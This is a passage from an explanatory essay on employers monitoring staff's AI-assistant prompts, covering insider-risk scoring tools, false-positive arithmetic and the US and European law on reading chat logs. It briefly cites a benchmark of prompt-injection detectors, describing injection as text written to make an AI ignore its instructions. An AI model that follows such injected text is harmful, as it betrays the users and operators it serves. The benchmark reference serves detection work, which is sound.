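Gu and colleagues call the general process "norm leakage". They suggest that a person who gives an obliging assistant hundreds of curt orders gets used to giving them, and that the assistant's flattery makes this worse. In one set of studies, 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or harming someone. A worker who gets that much approval all day may lose patience with a colleague who asks her to explain herself.

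Gu and colleagues propose a theory and report no new experiment. They acknowledge that most of the evidence covers effects within a single session. In a four-week study, people who used AI more also reported socialising less with other people, but every participant used AI, so there was no comparison group without it. Nobody knows how long the effects last or how large they are outside a laboratory. Gu and colleagues also accept that some people may practise patience with an assistant, and that others may be brisk with software but never with friends.

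If spillover is real and lasting, people who are rude to AI assistants would become ruder to colleagues. But this would be an effect of using AI, and a manager reading an employee's log wants to know about the character she already had. Tey and colleagues assigned participants to groups at random, which rules out prior character as the cause of the difference between the groups. Their experiments are therefore well suited to studying what AI does to people, but they contain no evidence that harsh judges, or people who are blunt with AI, were worse people to begin with.

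The difference matters because two different histories could produce the same log. The account manager might always have been short with people, in which case her prompts and her emails both reflect her temper. Or she might have written considerate emails for years, started using the assistant 40 times a day, and slowly begun to write to colleagues the way she writes prompts. Nobody could tell which happened from a log that starts on the day she got the assistant, but her emails from before that day might show it.

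Responsibility would also differ if the assistant has changed her manners, because her employer chose the assistant and may have pushed her to use it, as the medical-device company did with its monthly query target. The sensible response would be to tell staff about the effect or pick a different product. Gu and colleagues would like assistants to answer demeaning prompts calmly but firmly and to avoid flattery, though they say this needs to be tested to see whether it would help. Discipline would make sense only if she had mistreated a colleague, and the evidence would then be what she said to that colleague.

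Rudeness to an AI system could even reduce rudeness to people. Some employees may swear at the assistant so that they can be civil to colleagues a few minutes later. This is speculation, but so is a manager's assumption that anger at a machine will eventually be directed at a person.

### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models

On October 8, 2026, the AI vendor Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from November 12. Its *Usage Policy* lists this behaviour alongside bullying people and encouraging self-harm. The company said it would apply the ban only in extreme cases, where users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*.

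The ban does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in creative work, or testing and research. Goa gives the example of a programmer who swears at a bot that has just broken his software. The policy still allows this. The same exception clearly covers the account manager's insults after three bad merges. Anthropic listed these exceptions in its announcement, not in the policy itself, so a manager who read only the policy might think the ban is stricter than it is.

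The policy applies to anyone who types into Anthropic's products, including business customers' staff and people using another company's software that runs on Claude. Some workers will be subject to the rule without knowing it, because they don't know whose model their company's assistant uses. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the user, or limit, suspend or end their access. Claude may also end an extreme conversation in the Claude.ai app and in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*. Anthropic first gave some models this ability in August 2025, as a last resort after Claude has repeatedly refused and tried to change the subject. Claude is not supposed to use it on someone who seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

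The announcement drew a backlash. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a debate over whether users should have to treat software like a person. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea that AI could be conscious. He also calls efforts to protect the welfare of models "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He argues that teaching models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

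An employer doesn't have to decide between Anthropic and Suleyman. A firm that has agreed to a supplier's terms can expect its staff to keep to them, just as it can expect staff not to share passwords for software licensed per person. If a worker spends a week tormenting Claude on a workplace account, the firm may lose its access, and that is a reason to tell her to stop even if Claude feels nothing. The firm can treat this as a matter of conduct without concluding that she is cruel, and breaking the rule would not prove that she is.

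A charge of this kind needs the same investigation as any other. Asking the worker what she was doing is especially important because "no discernible purpose" is hard to judge from a log. The purpose of a test may appear only in an email from the person who requested it. Many firms will also have no rule that mentions the vendor's policy, and a worker who has seen neither such a rule nor the policy itself has a good defence against anything beyond a request to stop. If Anthropic has sent no warning and the firm has lost nothing, a quiet conversation is probably enough.

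Managers should read the rest of the policy before they rely on that one line. It also forbids customers to use Claude to rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent, or to build systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. If an employer uses Claude's recommendations to evaluate or discipline a worker, a qualified person must properly review them first, and the employer must tell the worker that it used AI. A firm that secretly had Claude search its staff's prompts for signs of bad temper could break Anthropic's rules more clearly than the account manager did by swearing.

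## Flagging workers as risks from their prompts

The account manager's prompts reached her manager only because someone in IT came across them. A firm with 10,000 employees can't rely on chance or pay people to read everything its staff type. It can buy software that scans prompts for signs that a worker may leak or steal data or harm someone, and uses them to calculate a risk score.

### From a prompt to a risk score

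Microsoft sells such software as part of Purview, its range of security and compliance tools. It lets employers check Copilot prompts and replies using keywords, patterns such as the format of a passport number, and classifiers (models trained to recognise a type of message, such as a threat). Office 365 for IT Pros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025) reports over 300 ready-made sensitive-information types, most of them pattern rules. A classifier can catch a threat that contains no listed word, but its matches are harder to predict. When a prompt matches, a reviewer can see its full text.

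Some classifiers look for conflict. Microsoft offers indicators of "employment stressor events", including emotional outbursts, bullying and failure to take criticism, on the theory that these can precede sabotage or leaks. The policy behind them covers Copilot as well as email and Teams, so the account manager's insults to her AI assistant could count as an outburst. All these indicators are off until the employer selects them.

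Purview also has a template for risky AI use. According to Microsoft's *MC947048* (2024), it covers Copilot and ChatGPT Enterprise prompts that contain sensitive information or "risky intent". The software also treats a Copilot response containing confidential information as risky activity, presumably even if the question was harmless.

The software normally scores a worker's match only after a triggering event, such as a resignation, which it can detect from the firm's HR system. One Microsoft template starts scoring people after a poor performance review, a demotion or a threatening message, and the message can count before anyone has reviewed it. Microsoft's *MC1102774* describes a later option to use activity in an AI app as the trigger.

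The score then depends on how often the activity happens and who does it. In one of Microsoft's examples, 10 events a day have a low impact on the score, 20 a medium impact and 30 a high impact. Optional boosters raise the score if the activity is unusual for that worker, if she has a previous confirmed violation, or if she is senior or handles a lot of sensitive material. A director can therefore score higher than a trainee who did the same thing. That makes sense if the score is meant to measure how much damage someone could do, but a manager could easily read it as the chance that the worker is guilty.

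The software labels each alert low, medium or high severity, using a calculation that employers can't customise, according to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities*. An analyst then either confirms the alert and opens a case or dismisses it as benign. By default, the analyst sees a pseudonym instead of the worker's name. Analysts can dismiss up to 400 alerts at once, so Microsoft presumably expects many to be of no interest.

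Workers can face consequences before anyone reviews an alert. An optional Microsoft feature automatically updates each worker's risk level and applies matching controls. Microsoft's *Configure Adaptive Protection* gives the example of blocking file sharing for workers at the highest level, letting those at the middle level override the block if they give a reason, and showing tips to those at the lowest. A worker wrongly placed at the highest level might be unable to send a client a file and not know why.

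### How often the flags are wrong

Nobody outside Microsoft has published error rates for these detectors on workers' prompts, and Microsoft's guides to the detectors don't include any. Microsoft warns that asking for more alerts may produce more false positives. Its software can recommend thresholds based on the previous ten days of staff activity. These thresholds help a firm get a manageable number of alerts, such as 20 a week, but it still won't know how many are correct.

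*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested similar tools that detect prompt injection, meaning text written to make an AI ignore its instructions. One detector scored above .98 out of 1 on the standard test but wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so most workers would see far fewer mistakes, though a firm's own security team might not. *PIDS-Bench* did not test Microsoft's detector, which is part of the default template for scanning Copilot, according to Microsoft's *MC947833*.

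*Lost in Moderation* (2025) ran over five million queries through five commercial content moderation services and found that they often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. A filter like this might flag a worker who asks an assistant to help her report a racist remark, and miss a coded insult.

The closest test to a full insider-risk product is a simulation. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) generated 51 days of records for an imaginary company, including chat messages, sign-ins and file copies, and had ten language models look for employees who posed a threat. On records from before the trouble started, eight of the models each flagged one of 48 innocent employees (about 2%), and another flagged 39. With only one error in 48, the true rate for those eight could plausibly be anything from well under 1% to about 11%.

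The simulation also included a phone scam. An employee named Jax phoned a colleague, Chris, and 17 minutes later someone signed in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call to the sign-in, but eight classed Chris, the victim, as a suspect. The other two cleared him on the grounds that he had been working normally on his own device at the same time. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may reason better.

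### Why most flags for a rare act are wrong

Suppose a firm scans the prompts of 10,000 workers, 20 of whom are stealing data. The scanner flags 80% of the thieves (16 people) and 2% of everyone else (about 200 people), so only about 7% of the people it flags are thieves. The table shows the results for other numbers.

| Thieves among 10,000 workers | Share of thieves caught | Share of others flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
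|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 2% | 16 | 200 | 7% |
| 20 | 100% | 2% | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| 20 | 80% | 0.2% | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| 20 | 80% | 0.02% | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| 500 | 80% | 2% | 400 | 190 | 68% |

Even if the scanner caught every thief, its flags would be barely more accurate, because almost all the errors come from the 9,980 people who aren't stealing. For half the flags to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 0.16% of those people, or one in 620. A rule that looks for a fixed pattern might be that accurate, but a model used to guess people's intentions from a few sentences probably won't be.

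An employer can also make more of its flags correct by scanning only a higher-risk group. Suppose 300 of the workers have resigned, and 12 of the 20 thieves are among them. Used only on those 300, the same scanner would flag about ten thieves and six innocent people, so about 63% of its flags would be correct. This is the best argument for combining prompts with a signal such as a resignation. It holds only if leavers are more likely to steal, and the firm would miss the eight thieves who are staying.

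Whether a 7% success rate is good enough depends on what the firm does with the flags. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each of the 216 flags, checking export records without telling anyone, this takes 36 hours and may find 16 thieves, which many firms would think worthwhile. If the firm suspended everyone flagged, it would suspend more than 12 innocent people for each thief.

If the firm scans every month and each month's errors are independent, an innocent worker's chance of being flagged at least once in a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. The firm would then flag roughly 2,150 innocent people over the year.

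In practice, the false flags are unlikely to be independent, because people do much the same work each month. Suppose they all fall on a tenth of the innocent staff, such as those in security, HR and legal, who write about theft and harassment as part of their jobs. The scanner would have to wrongly flag 20% of this group each month to produce the same 2% rate overall. Within a year, it would flag 93% of the group at least once and no other innocent staff. That is about 930 people instead of 2,150, but many of them would be flagged several times. A manager might mistake those repeated flags for a pattern of suspicious behaviour, even though they all have the same innocent cause.

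### Leaked passwords and "disloyalty"

Software makes fewer mistakes when it looks for something with a definite format. Many access keys, the machine-made passwords that let one program log in to another, have a fixed length and opening characters. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested three scanners that look for leaked keys, including Mishra's own. Mishra's scanner caught more than 99% of artificially generated keys in most settings, but only 52% of those that ended in a hyphen. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed most types of key completely if the character after the key was not on a built-in list.

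Real text is messier, and tools that search it for secrets make many mistakes. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), 75% of the most precise tool's flags were right, but it found only 6% of the leaked secrets. For five of the nine tools, fewer than 7% of flags were right. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) looked for keys in real chatbot conversations. Pattern rules picked out 1,380 conversations, a second filter cut these to 209, and a manual check found real keys in 111. The two-stage search was therefore right a little over half the time, though the filter may also have removed some real keys.

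An employer can tolerate those error rates. A reviewer can often tell quickly whether a string of characters is a real key, and if it is, the employer can replace it. Nobody has to judge the worker, who loses nothing if the flag is wrong.

A score for "disloyalty" is harder to check than one for data theft. A worker might ask an assistant to improve her CV, compare her salary with the market rate or explain how to report wrongdoing, and loyal workers do all of these things. If the software flags her, the firm has no record that shows whether she is disloyal, so it can't measure how often the score is wrong. With data theft, it can at least count the thefts it discovers.

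Inferring a worker's personality first, and then disloyalty from personality, would not help much. Popa, Cola and colleagues, in *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people’s personality*, list detecting insider threats as a use for personality inference, but the three older models they tested did little better than guessing. Purview has no disloyalty score, but its template that uses poor reviews, demotions and hostile messages comes fairly close. Microsoft's guide calls that template's settings "disgruntlement indicators".

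### Honesty tests and lie detectors

Employers used written integrity tests to measure honesty long before AI assistants existed. These tests ask people about their attitudes to theft, what they have stolen, or broader matters such as how much they like taking risks. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge et al., 2012) combined 104 studies of them. After an adjustment for measurement error, the scores correlated with harmful conduct at work at .32 on average. The correlation was .42 when people reported their own misconduct but only .15 when researchers relied on employers' records.

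The higher figure is only about as strong as the link between conscientiousness and rule-breaking. Records miss a lot of misconduct, and people who admit to theft on a test may be more willing to admit to it in a survey, so the true figure is probably between the two. Even a questionnaire written to measure honesty is therefore a weak guide to how one person will behave.

A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, sweating and signs of heart activity while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's 2003 review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, concluded that a polygraph can distinguish lies from truth much better than chance but far from perfectly when the questions concern a specific incident and the person has no training in beating the test. The review was more sceptical about screening people when there is no specific incident to ask about. In its example,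 an agency tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees.

The US federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff. It covers devices, so it does not apply to written honesty tests, although Massachusetts bans those as well.

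The evidence on accuracy explains only part of this. Congress was also reacting to the procedure, in which an examiner attached applicants to a machine, could ask about their private lives, and could keep them from getting a job by giving an opinion they had no way to rebut. Answering a questionnaire is less frightening. In 1990, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that research neither clearly supported nor dismissed the claim that honesty tests predict dishonesty, which may help explain why federal law still doesn't ban them.

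The Act makes an exception for investigations of a specific theft. An employer may ask a worker to take a polygraph test if she had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect her. Those conditions raise the base rate of guilt among the workers tested, much as scanning only departing workers raises it among those scanned. Even then, the employer can't dismiss her on the result alone.

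Far fewer than 104 studies support risk scores based on prompts. These scores also give the worker less chance to consider her words than either of the older methods. Someone taking an honesty test knows its purpose and can think about her answers, whereas the account manager thought she was fixing a spreadsheet.

### What happens when workers know the rules

People change their behaviour once they know what is being measured, as staff at the medical-device company did when they padded their queries. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) describes a headset assistant at Burger King that can detect whether staff say "please" and "thank you". The company said it did not intend to score individuals on these phrases. If it did score them, staff would soon use the phrases much more often, and the count would become a worse measure of courtesy.

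The people most likely to adapt to risk scores are the ones the firm wants to catch. A worker who plans to take the client list can ask a chatbot on her own phone. An innocent worker often doesn't know that her question looks suspicious, so she has no reason to hide it. Suppose that once staff at the invented firm hear about the scanner, it catches 20% of thieves instead of 80%, but still flags 2% of everyone else. It would then flag four thieves and 200 innocent people, so only 2% of its flags would be right. A firm that tested the scanner before telling staff about it would greatly overestimate how well it would work once they knew.

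Flagging may deter some thieves from stealing, which would be a real benefit, but we can't tell how many from the flags. People may also find it harder to hide their mood than to hide a question. In Flynt's simulation, Jax deliberately kept his messages neutral, but eight of the ten models still listed a change of tone as evidence against him. The models had his full message history and a description of what to look for.

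Publicity does much less harm to a password detector, because people usually paste passwords by accident and aren't trying to evade it. Knowing about the detector may also make them more careful.

### When another model summarises the alert

A summary can help an analyst who has 216 flags to check. Purview's AI triage agent ranks alerts by urgency, using factors such as a recent resignation, and employers can tell it in ordinary language what to prioritise, according to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents*. Copilot can then summarise each alert, drawing on all of that worker's alerts and highlighting her "top risk factors". Microsoft recommends these summaries to short-staffed firms because an analyst can read one without opening the alert. Petri's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management Gets New Unified Alert Experience* reports that the summaries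 now appear in the list of alerts.

For the account manager, such a summary might read: "Hostile language, then a question about copying client data. Later asked how to avoid detection by IT." Each part of this invented summary is roughly accurate, but it leaves out the marketing team's request for the contact details. A summary built around risk factors will tend to omit innocent explanations because they aren't risk factors. At BT, the managers overlooked the remark that supported Jack Caird even though it was in the investigators' report. A manager given only a summary might never have seen it.

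Managers may also mistake the summary for a second opinion. If a classifier misreads a joke as a threat and a language model then describes "threatening messages", the manager seems to have two pieces of evidence, but the summary only repeats the classifier's mistake. Microsoft's guide says the summaries highlight "intent", which is usually what a prompt shows least clearly. The models that accused Chris in Flynt's simulation made this kind of error, because they got the events right but drew the wrong conclusion about him.

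A firm can reduce these problems by also asking the model for evidence in the worker's favour, and by having whoever makes the decision read the original conversation. Nobody could read every prompt that 10,000 people type, but few flags should lead to a decision about someone's job, and reading the conversation in each of those cases may take only a few minutes.

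## The law on collecting and reading logs

The supplier needs a legal right to open the account manager's chats before anyone there reads them. In the United States, that right depends mostly on who provides the account and what the firm has told its staff. In Europe, the firm also needs a good enough reason to read the chats, even if it owns the laptop and pays for the software. Courts have said very little about employers opening workers' AI chats, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases about phones, pagers, email and instant messages.

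### American wiretap and storage law

The two most important federal statutes took roughly their present form in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of electronic communications. Federal appeals courts have generally read "intercept" to mean capturing a message while it is being sent, so opening a saved copy later doesn't count. The Stored Communications Act covers saved copies, and forbids accessing a communications service without authorisation and obtaining messages stored there.

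A prompt to Copilot is probably an electronic communication, because the definition covers almost any transfer of writing over a network and does not require a human reader. But both statutes have exceptions that usually cover employers.

The Wiretap Act makes an exception when one party to a communication consents, unless the person intercepting it means to commit a crime or a civil wrong. If the account manager signed a policy saying the firm records and may read her prompts, she has almost certainly consented. A vague policy is riskier for the firm. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a telephone saleswoman knew that her employer monitored sales calls. A supervisor listened in while a friend asked her about a job interview at another company. The appeals court held that she had consented to monitoring of her sales calls, but of personal calls only until it was clear they were personal.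 A firm that tells staff it checks prompts "for data security" could face a similar argument if it reads an employee's chat about a job hunt in real time.

Another exception protects whoever provides the service. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an insurer searched an agent's email on its own server because it feared he was offering its customers to competitors. The court held that the Stored Communications Act allowed the search because Nationwide ran the system that stored the messages.

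Most AI chats are stored on a vendor's servers, which complicates the argument. The vendor can authorise an employer's administrators to search them, as the big vendors do. But the Act limits when a vendor may hand over the contents of messages. A vendor that counts as a communications service generally needs the consent of the sender or recipient, while one that counts as storing or processing data for a customer can rely on the paying customer's consent. An AI assistant looks more like the second kind, but I know of no settled answer, though a worker's own consent avoids the problem.

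A personal chatbot account is much better protected. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), a New York gym owner used a former employee's Hotmail password, saved on a work computer, to read his email. The firm's policy said staff had no privacy in anything on its machines, but the court held that the policy did not cover messages on Microsoft's servers and that the owner had broken the Stored Communications Act. A supervisor who finds the account manager's personal ChatGPT account still signed in and reads her history would be in much the same legal position.

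Software that captures her personal prompts as she sends them raises an issue under the Wiretap Act instead, so the firm would need her consent or another exception. Some states, including California, require the consent of every party to a confidential communication. When the other party is a chatbot, it is unclear whether the vendor must also consent.

### Public employers and the police pager

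The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, also applies to government employers. The leading case on electronic messages is *City of Ontario v. Quon*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2010.

Jeff Quon was a police sergeant in Ontario, California. The city gave him a pager with a monthly limit on characters, and he kept going over it. The city's written policy allowed it to monitor email and internet use, and officers had heard that it treated pager messages the same way. But the lieutenant in charge had told Quon that he would not read the messages if Quon paid for the excess. The police chief later obtained two months of transcripts from the pager company to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. Many of the messages were personal and some were sexual. Quon sent or received 456 messages during working hours in one month, and at most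 57 of them concerned work.

The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that Quon could reasonably expect some privacy. It still upheld the search, because the chief had a legitimate work-related reason and the search was not excessive. Investigators had looked at only two months of messages and removed those from Quon's time off duty. The court added that the city did not have to choose the least intrusive method.

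A city that wants to know whether its ChatGPT licences are worth the money could therefore probably read a sample of a clerk's chats from working hours. It would have a weaker case for reading what she typed at midnight, or everything she had typed since she got the account. If her manager has told her that nobody looks at the chats, she can argue, as Quon did, that the manager's promise matters more than the written policy.

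*Quon* gives little support for a city's search of a clerk's personal chatbot account on her own phone, because the pager in that case belonged to the city. Under the main opinion in an earlier case, *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), the relaxed standard for workplace searches does not necessarily apply to a handbag that an employee brings to the office.

### Personal accounts on work laptops

Marina Stengart, a nursing manager in New Jersey, emailed her lawyer from her personal Yahoo account on her work laptop. She did not know the browser was saving copies of the pages. After she left and sued her employer, Loving Care, for discrimination, the company had an expert copy the laptop's hard drive, and its lawyers read the emails.

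In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee could reasonably expect emails to her lawyer to stay private, even though she sent them from a company laptop. She had used a password-protected personal account and had not saved the password on the laptop. The company's policy allowed occasional personal use and did not mention personal web-based accounts or warn that the laptop stored copies of emails. The court also held that even a clear policy could not entitle an employer to read a worker's messages to her lawyer on such an account. Loving Care could have disciplined her for spending too long on personal email without reading the emails.

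The ruling binds only New Jersey's courts, and it depends partly on the special protection for talking to a lawyer. A chatbot is not a lawyer, and the federal court in *Heppner* gave no protection to a defendant's chats with Claude. The rest of the reasoning fits a personal chatbot account well. If the account manager used her own Claude account on a work laptop and the firm's policy covered only "company systems", a court that followed *Stengart* might well protect the copies in her browser. Her claim would be weaker if the policy named personal AI accounts and explained what the laptop records.

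Her claim would be even weaker if she had used her workplace account. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Company* (2011), a California worker emailed her lawyer from her company address despite warnings that the company could read her messages. The court compared this to consulting a lawyer in the employer's conference room, in a loud voice, with the door open.

### State notice laws and the Meta lawsuit

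Some states require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring. New York employers must post a notice where everyone can see it, and must also give it to new staff in writing and have them acknowledge it. The notice has to cover any electronic transmission or internet use, which is broad enough to include prompts. Delaware employers can choose between a daily notice and a single one that the worker acknowledges. Connecticut also requires written notice, but employers can skip it when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that workers are breaking the law or violating others' legal rights, and monitoring may produce evidence.

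These laws require little more than notice. An employer that has given proper notice does not need a reason to read the logs, and the fines for violations are small, starting at $500 in New York and Connecticut and $100 in Delaware. California's consumer privacy law goes further for larger businesses. It covers employees' data, and requires a firm to disclose why it collects the data and to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for that purpose.

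Many states also bar employers from demanding access to workers' personal accounts. California's law defines social media to include "online services or accounts", which probably covers a personal ChatGPT account. But the law lets employers ask for material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

A dispute at Meta shows how using workers' data can cause more legal trouble than collecting it. In April 2026, Meta announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the company said it would not use the data for any other purpose. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the tool, and Meta then let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

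In July, 26 employees whom Meta had selected for layoffs sued the company in a federal court in California. They allege that Meta used keystroke and activity data, figures on how much each person used AI, and internal AI systems to help choose about 8,000 people to lay off. According to *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026), they say this counted against anyone who had been on medical or family leave. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that people, not AI, made the decisions. *Employee monitoring vs listening* (Human Resources Director, 2026) also lists screen content, messages and email among the data that Meta allegedly used.

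Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes a passage of the complaint in which the workers also allege that Meta used Metamate, its internal AI assistant, to help score and rank people. That is different from alleging that managers read what people had typed into it. It is unclear whether the keystroke data in the complaint came from the tool that Meta announced in April.

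Judge William Orrick refused to issue a temporary order halting the layoffs, according to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta’s Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that he might still issue a longer-lasting order after seeing more evidence of how Meta chose people. Nobody has yet proved the allegations. The federal laws that Ortutay and Olson list concern leave, disability, pregnancy and discrimination, not wiretapping or privacy. That may be because American employers can usually collect such data lawfully if they have warned their staff.

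### What Europe's human rights court requires

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. It recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007. When he denied using the account for personal purposes, the company produced 45 pages of his messages, including exchanges with his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. A few of the messages came from his separate personal account. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

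In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee's right to respect for his private life and correspondence. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, not companies, but its 46 member states, including the UK, must make sure that their law protects workers from private employers too. The court listed six matters that national courts should consider.

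An employer should tell workers clearly and in advance that it may monitor their messages, and how. Bărbulescu knew about the ban on personal use, but the company had not told him beforehand that it might read the contents of his messages. A vendor's notice that an administrator "may be able to" see chats probably isn't enough, because the account manager can't learn from it whether her employer reads her chats, or why.

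**Extent.** Reading the content of messages is more intrusive than recording when someone sent them. The length of the monitoring and the number of people who see the results also matter. A Microsoft audit entry showing that the account manager used Copilot in Excel at 11:03 is a mild intrusion. Reading a year of her prompts, which Microsoft keeps in a separate record, would be far more intrusive than reading Bărbulescu's week of messages.

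The employer needs a legitimate reason to monitor messages, and a stronger one to read their content. The Romanian courts mentioned damage to computer systems, liability for illegal acts online and leaks of trade secrets. The European court considered these risks theoretical, because nobody had suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. By the same reasoning, an employer could not justify reading one worker's chats merely by pointing out that workers sometimes leak data to chatbots.

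The court asks whether the employer could have achieved its aim by a less intrusive method than reading everything. For example, a firm worried about passwords in prompts can block them automatically, and a firm that wants to know whether employees use their licences can count the audit entries.

The consequences for the worker matter, and so does whether the employer used the results for its declared purpose. If the supplier collects prompts to stop leaks and then uses them to discuss the account manager's temper, it has gone beyond that purpose.

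The employer should not be able to open the content of logs unless it has warned the worker beforehand. Restricting the search tools to compliance staff helps only if they must ask for a reason before running a search that a manager requests.

Employers can sometimes monitor staff without advance notice. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket with large unexplained losses hid cameras over its tills for ten days and caught staff stealing. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because the manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and the filming was limited in place and time. A firm with good evidence that an employee is sending its client list to a competitor through an AI tool could make a similar case for checking that employee's logs without warning.

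### Data protection and works councils

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as the firm starts keeping the log. The firm needs a lawful basis for collecting the chats and for each later use. Employers most often rely on legitimate interests, which requires the firm to identify a real interest, such as protecting client data, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the worker's interests don't outweigh it. Routine reading tends to fail the second requirement, because a firm can search the logs for its client list without anyone reading an account manager's chats about her landlord.

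Under the GDPR, an employee's consent to having her logs collected and read is valid only if she can refuse or withdraw it without suffering any harm. Few people feel free to refuse their employer, so European data protection authorities have long advised employers not to rely on consent. This is the sharpest contrast with American law, where a consent form signed on the first day of a job can settle most of the legal question.

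The GDPR also requires a firm to tell workers what data it collects, why, and how long it will keep it. Some firms may not know exactly what their monitoring software collects. ABC News reports that an investigation by three American universities found that common monitoring programs had passed workers' names and email addresses to outside companies without clearly disclosing it. A firm must also use the data only for the purposes it gave or for compatible ones. If a European employer collected keystrokes only to train AI and then used them to choose people for layoffs, it would find the change very hard to defend.

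A firm has to carry out an impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them, before any monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to workers. Scanning everyone's prompts for signs of misconduct would almost certainly require one. The firm also needs a further legal ground to process data about health, religion, sexuality or trade union membership. This rule is hard to apply to AI logs, because a firm can't know which chats mention someone's illness until a person or a program has read them.

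In 2020, the Hamburg regulator fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million because managers at its Nuremberg service centre had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Much of the information came from casual conversation, and up to 50 managers could read it. The fine is the largest for this sort of record-keeping. The logs of an AI assistant that many people confide in could contain similar information without any manager taking notes.

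In some countries, workers' representatives also have a say before the firm introduces the technology. A German works council, a body that employees elect, has a right of co-determination over technology that monitors behaviour or performance. The courts have long held that the technology need only be capable of monitoring, although the law says "designed" to monitor, so a workplace assistant that logs prompts under each person's name almost certainly qualifies. If the firm and the council can't agree on who may read the logs and when, a conciliation board decides.

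This right depends on whether the employer can access the chats. In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. Only OpenAI could see those chats, so the employer could not use them to monitor anyone. The court would probably have ruled differently if staff had used a company account with a compliance export.

### British guidance and a consultation without an outcome

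The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. In its 2023 monitoring guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office advises employers that consent is usually the wrong legal basis, that they should use the least intrusive method, and that covert monitoring is justified only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. Separate interception rules let a business record communications on its own systems for purposes such as detecting misuse, if it has made reasonable efforts to tell users that it may do so.

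The UK government believes that employers don't always understand these duties or apply them consistently, and it consulted on how to respond from July 8 to September 30, 2026. It set out three possible measures, with no settled preference, and said that doing nothing was also a legitimate outcome.

One is a statutory code of practice. An employer would not face a penalty just for ignoring the code, but if a worker won a claim such as unfair dismissal, a tribunal could change her compensation by up to 25% because the employer had unreasonably failed to follow it. The government's example is a firm that introduces keystroke logging without explaining its purpose and later relies on the data to dismiss someone.

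Another option is to require employers by law to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives before introducing monitoring technology. Employers would have to try to reach agreement but could go ahead without it, so the duty would be weaker than a German works council's right. The remaining option is guidance with no legal force.

The duty to consult is hard to apply to AI assistants. The consultation defines monitoring technology by what employers use it for, including observing behaviour and communications. A firm that buys Copilot to help with spreadsheets may therefore not introduce monitoring technology until, say, a year later, when someone in IT switches on a policy that scans prompts. The government acknowledges that firms often introduce monitoring through pilots and updates, which makes it hard to say when a duty to consult would begin. The law would need to make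 clear that switching on prompt scanning counts as introducing monitoring technology.

No outcome appears to have been announced. On December 3, 2026, *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still described the matter as under consideration.

### A month of chats, with no suspicion

Suppose nobody suspects the account manager of anything, but her manager asks the compliance team for the last month of her Copilot chats because he wants to know what she is like.

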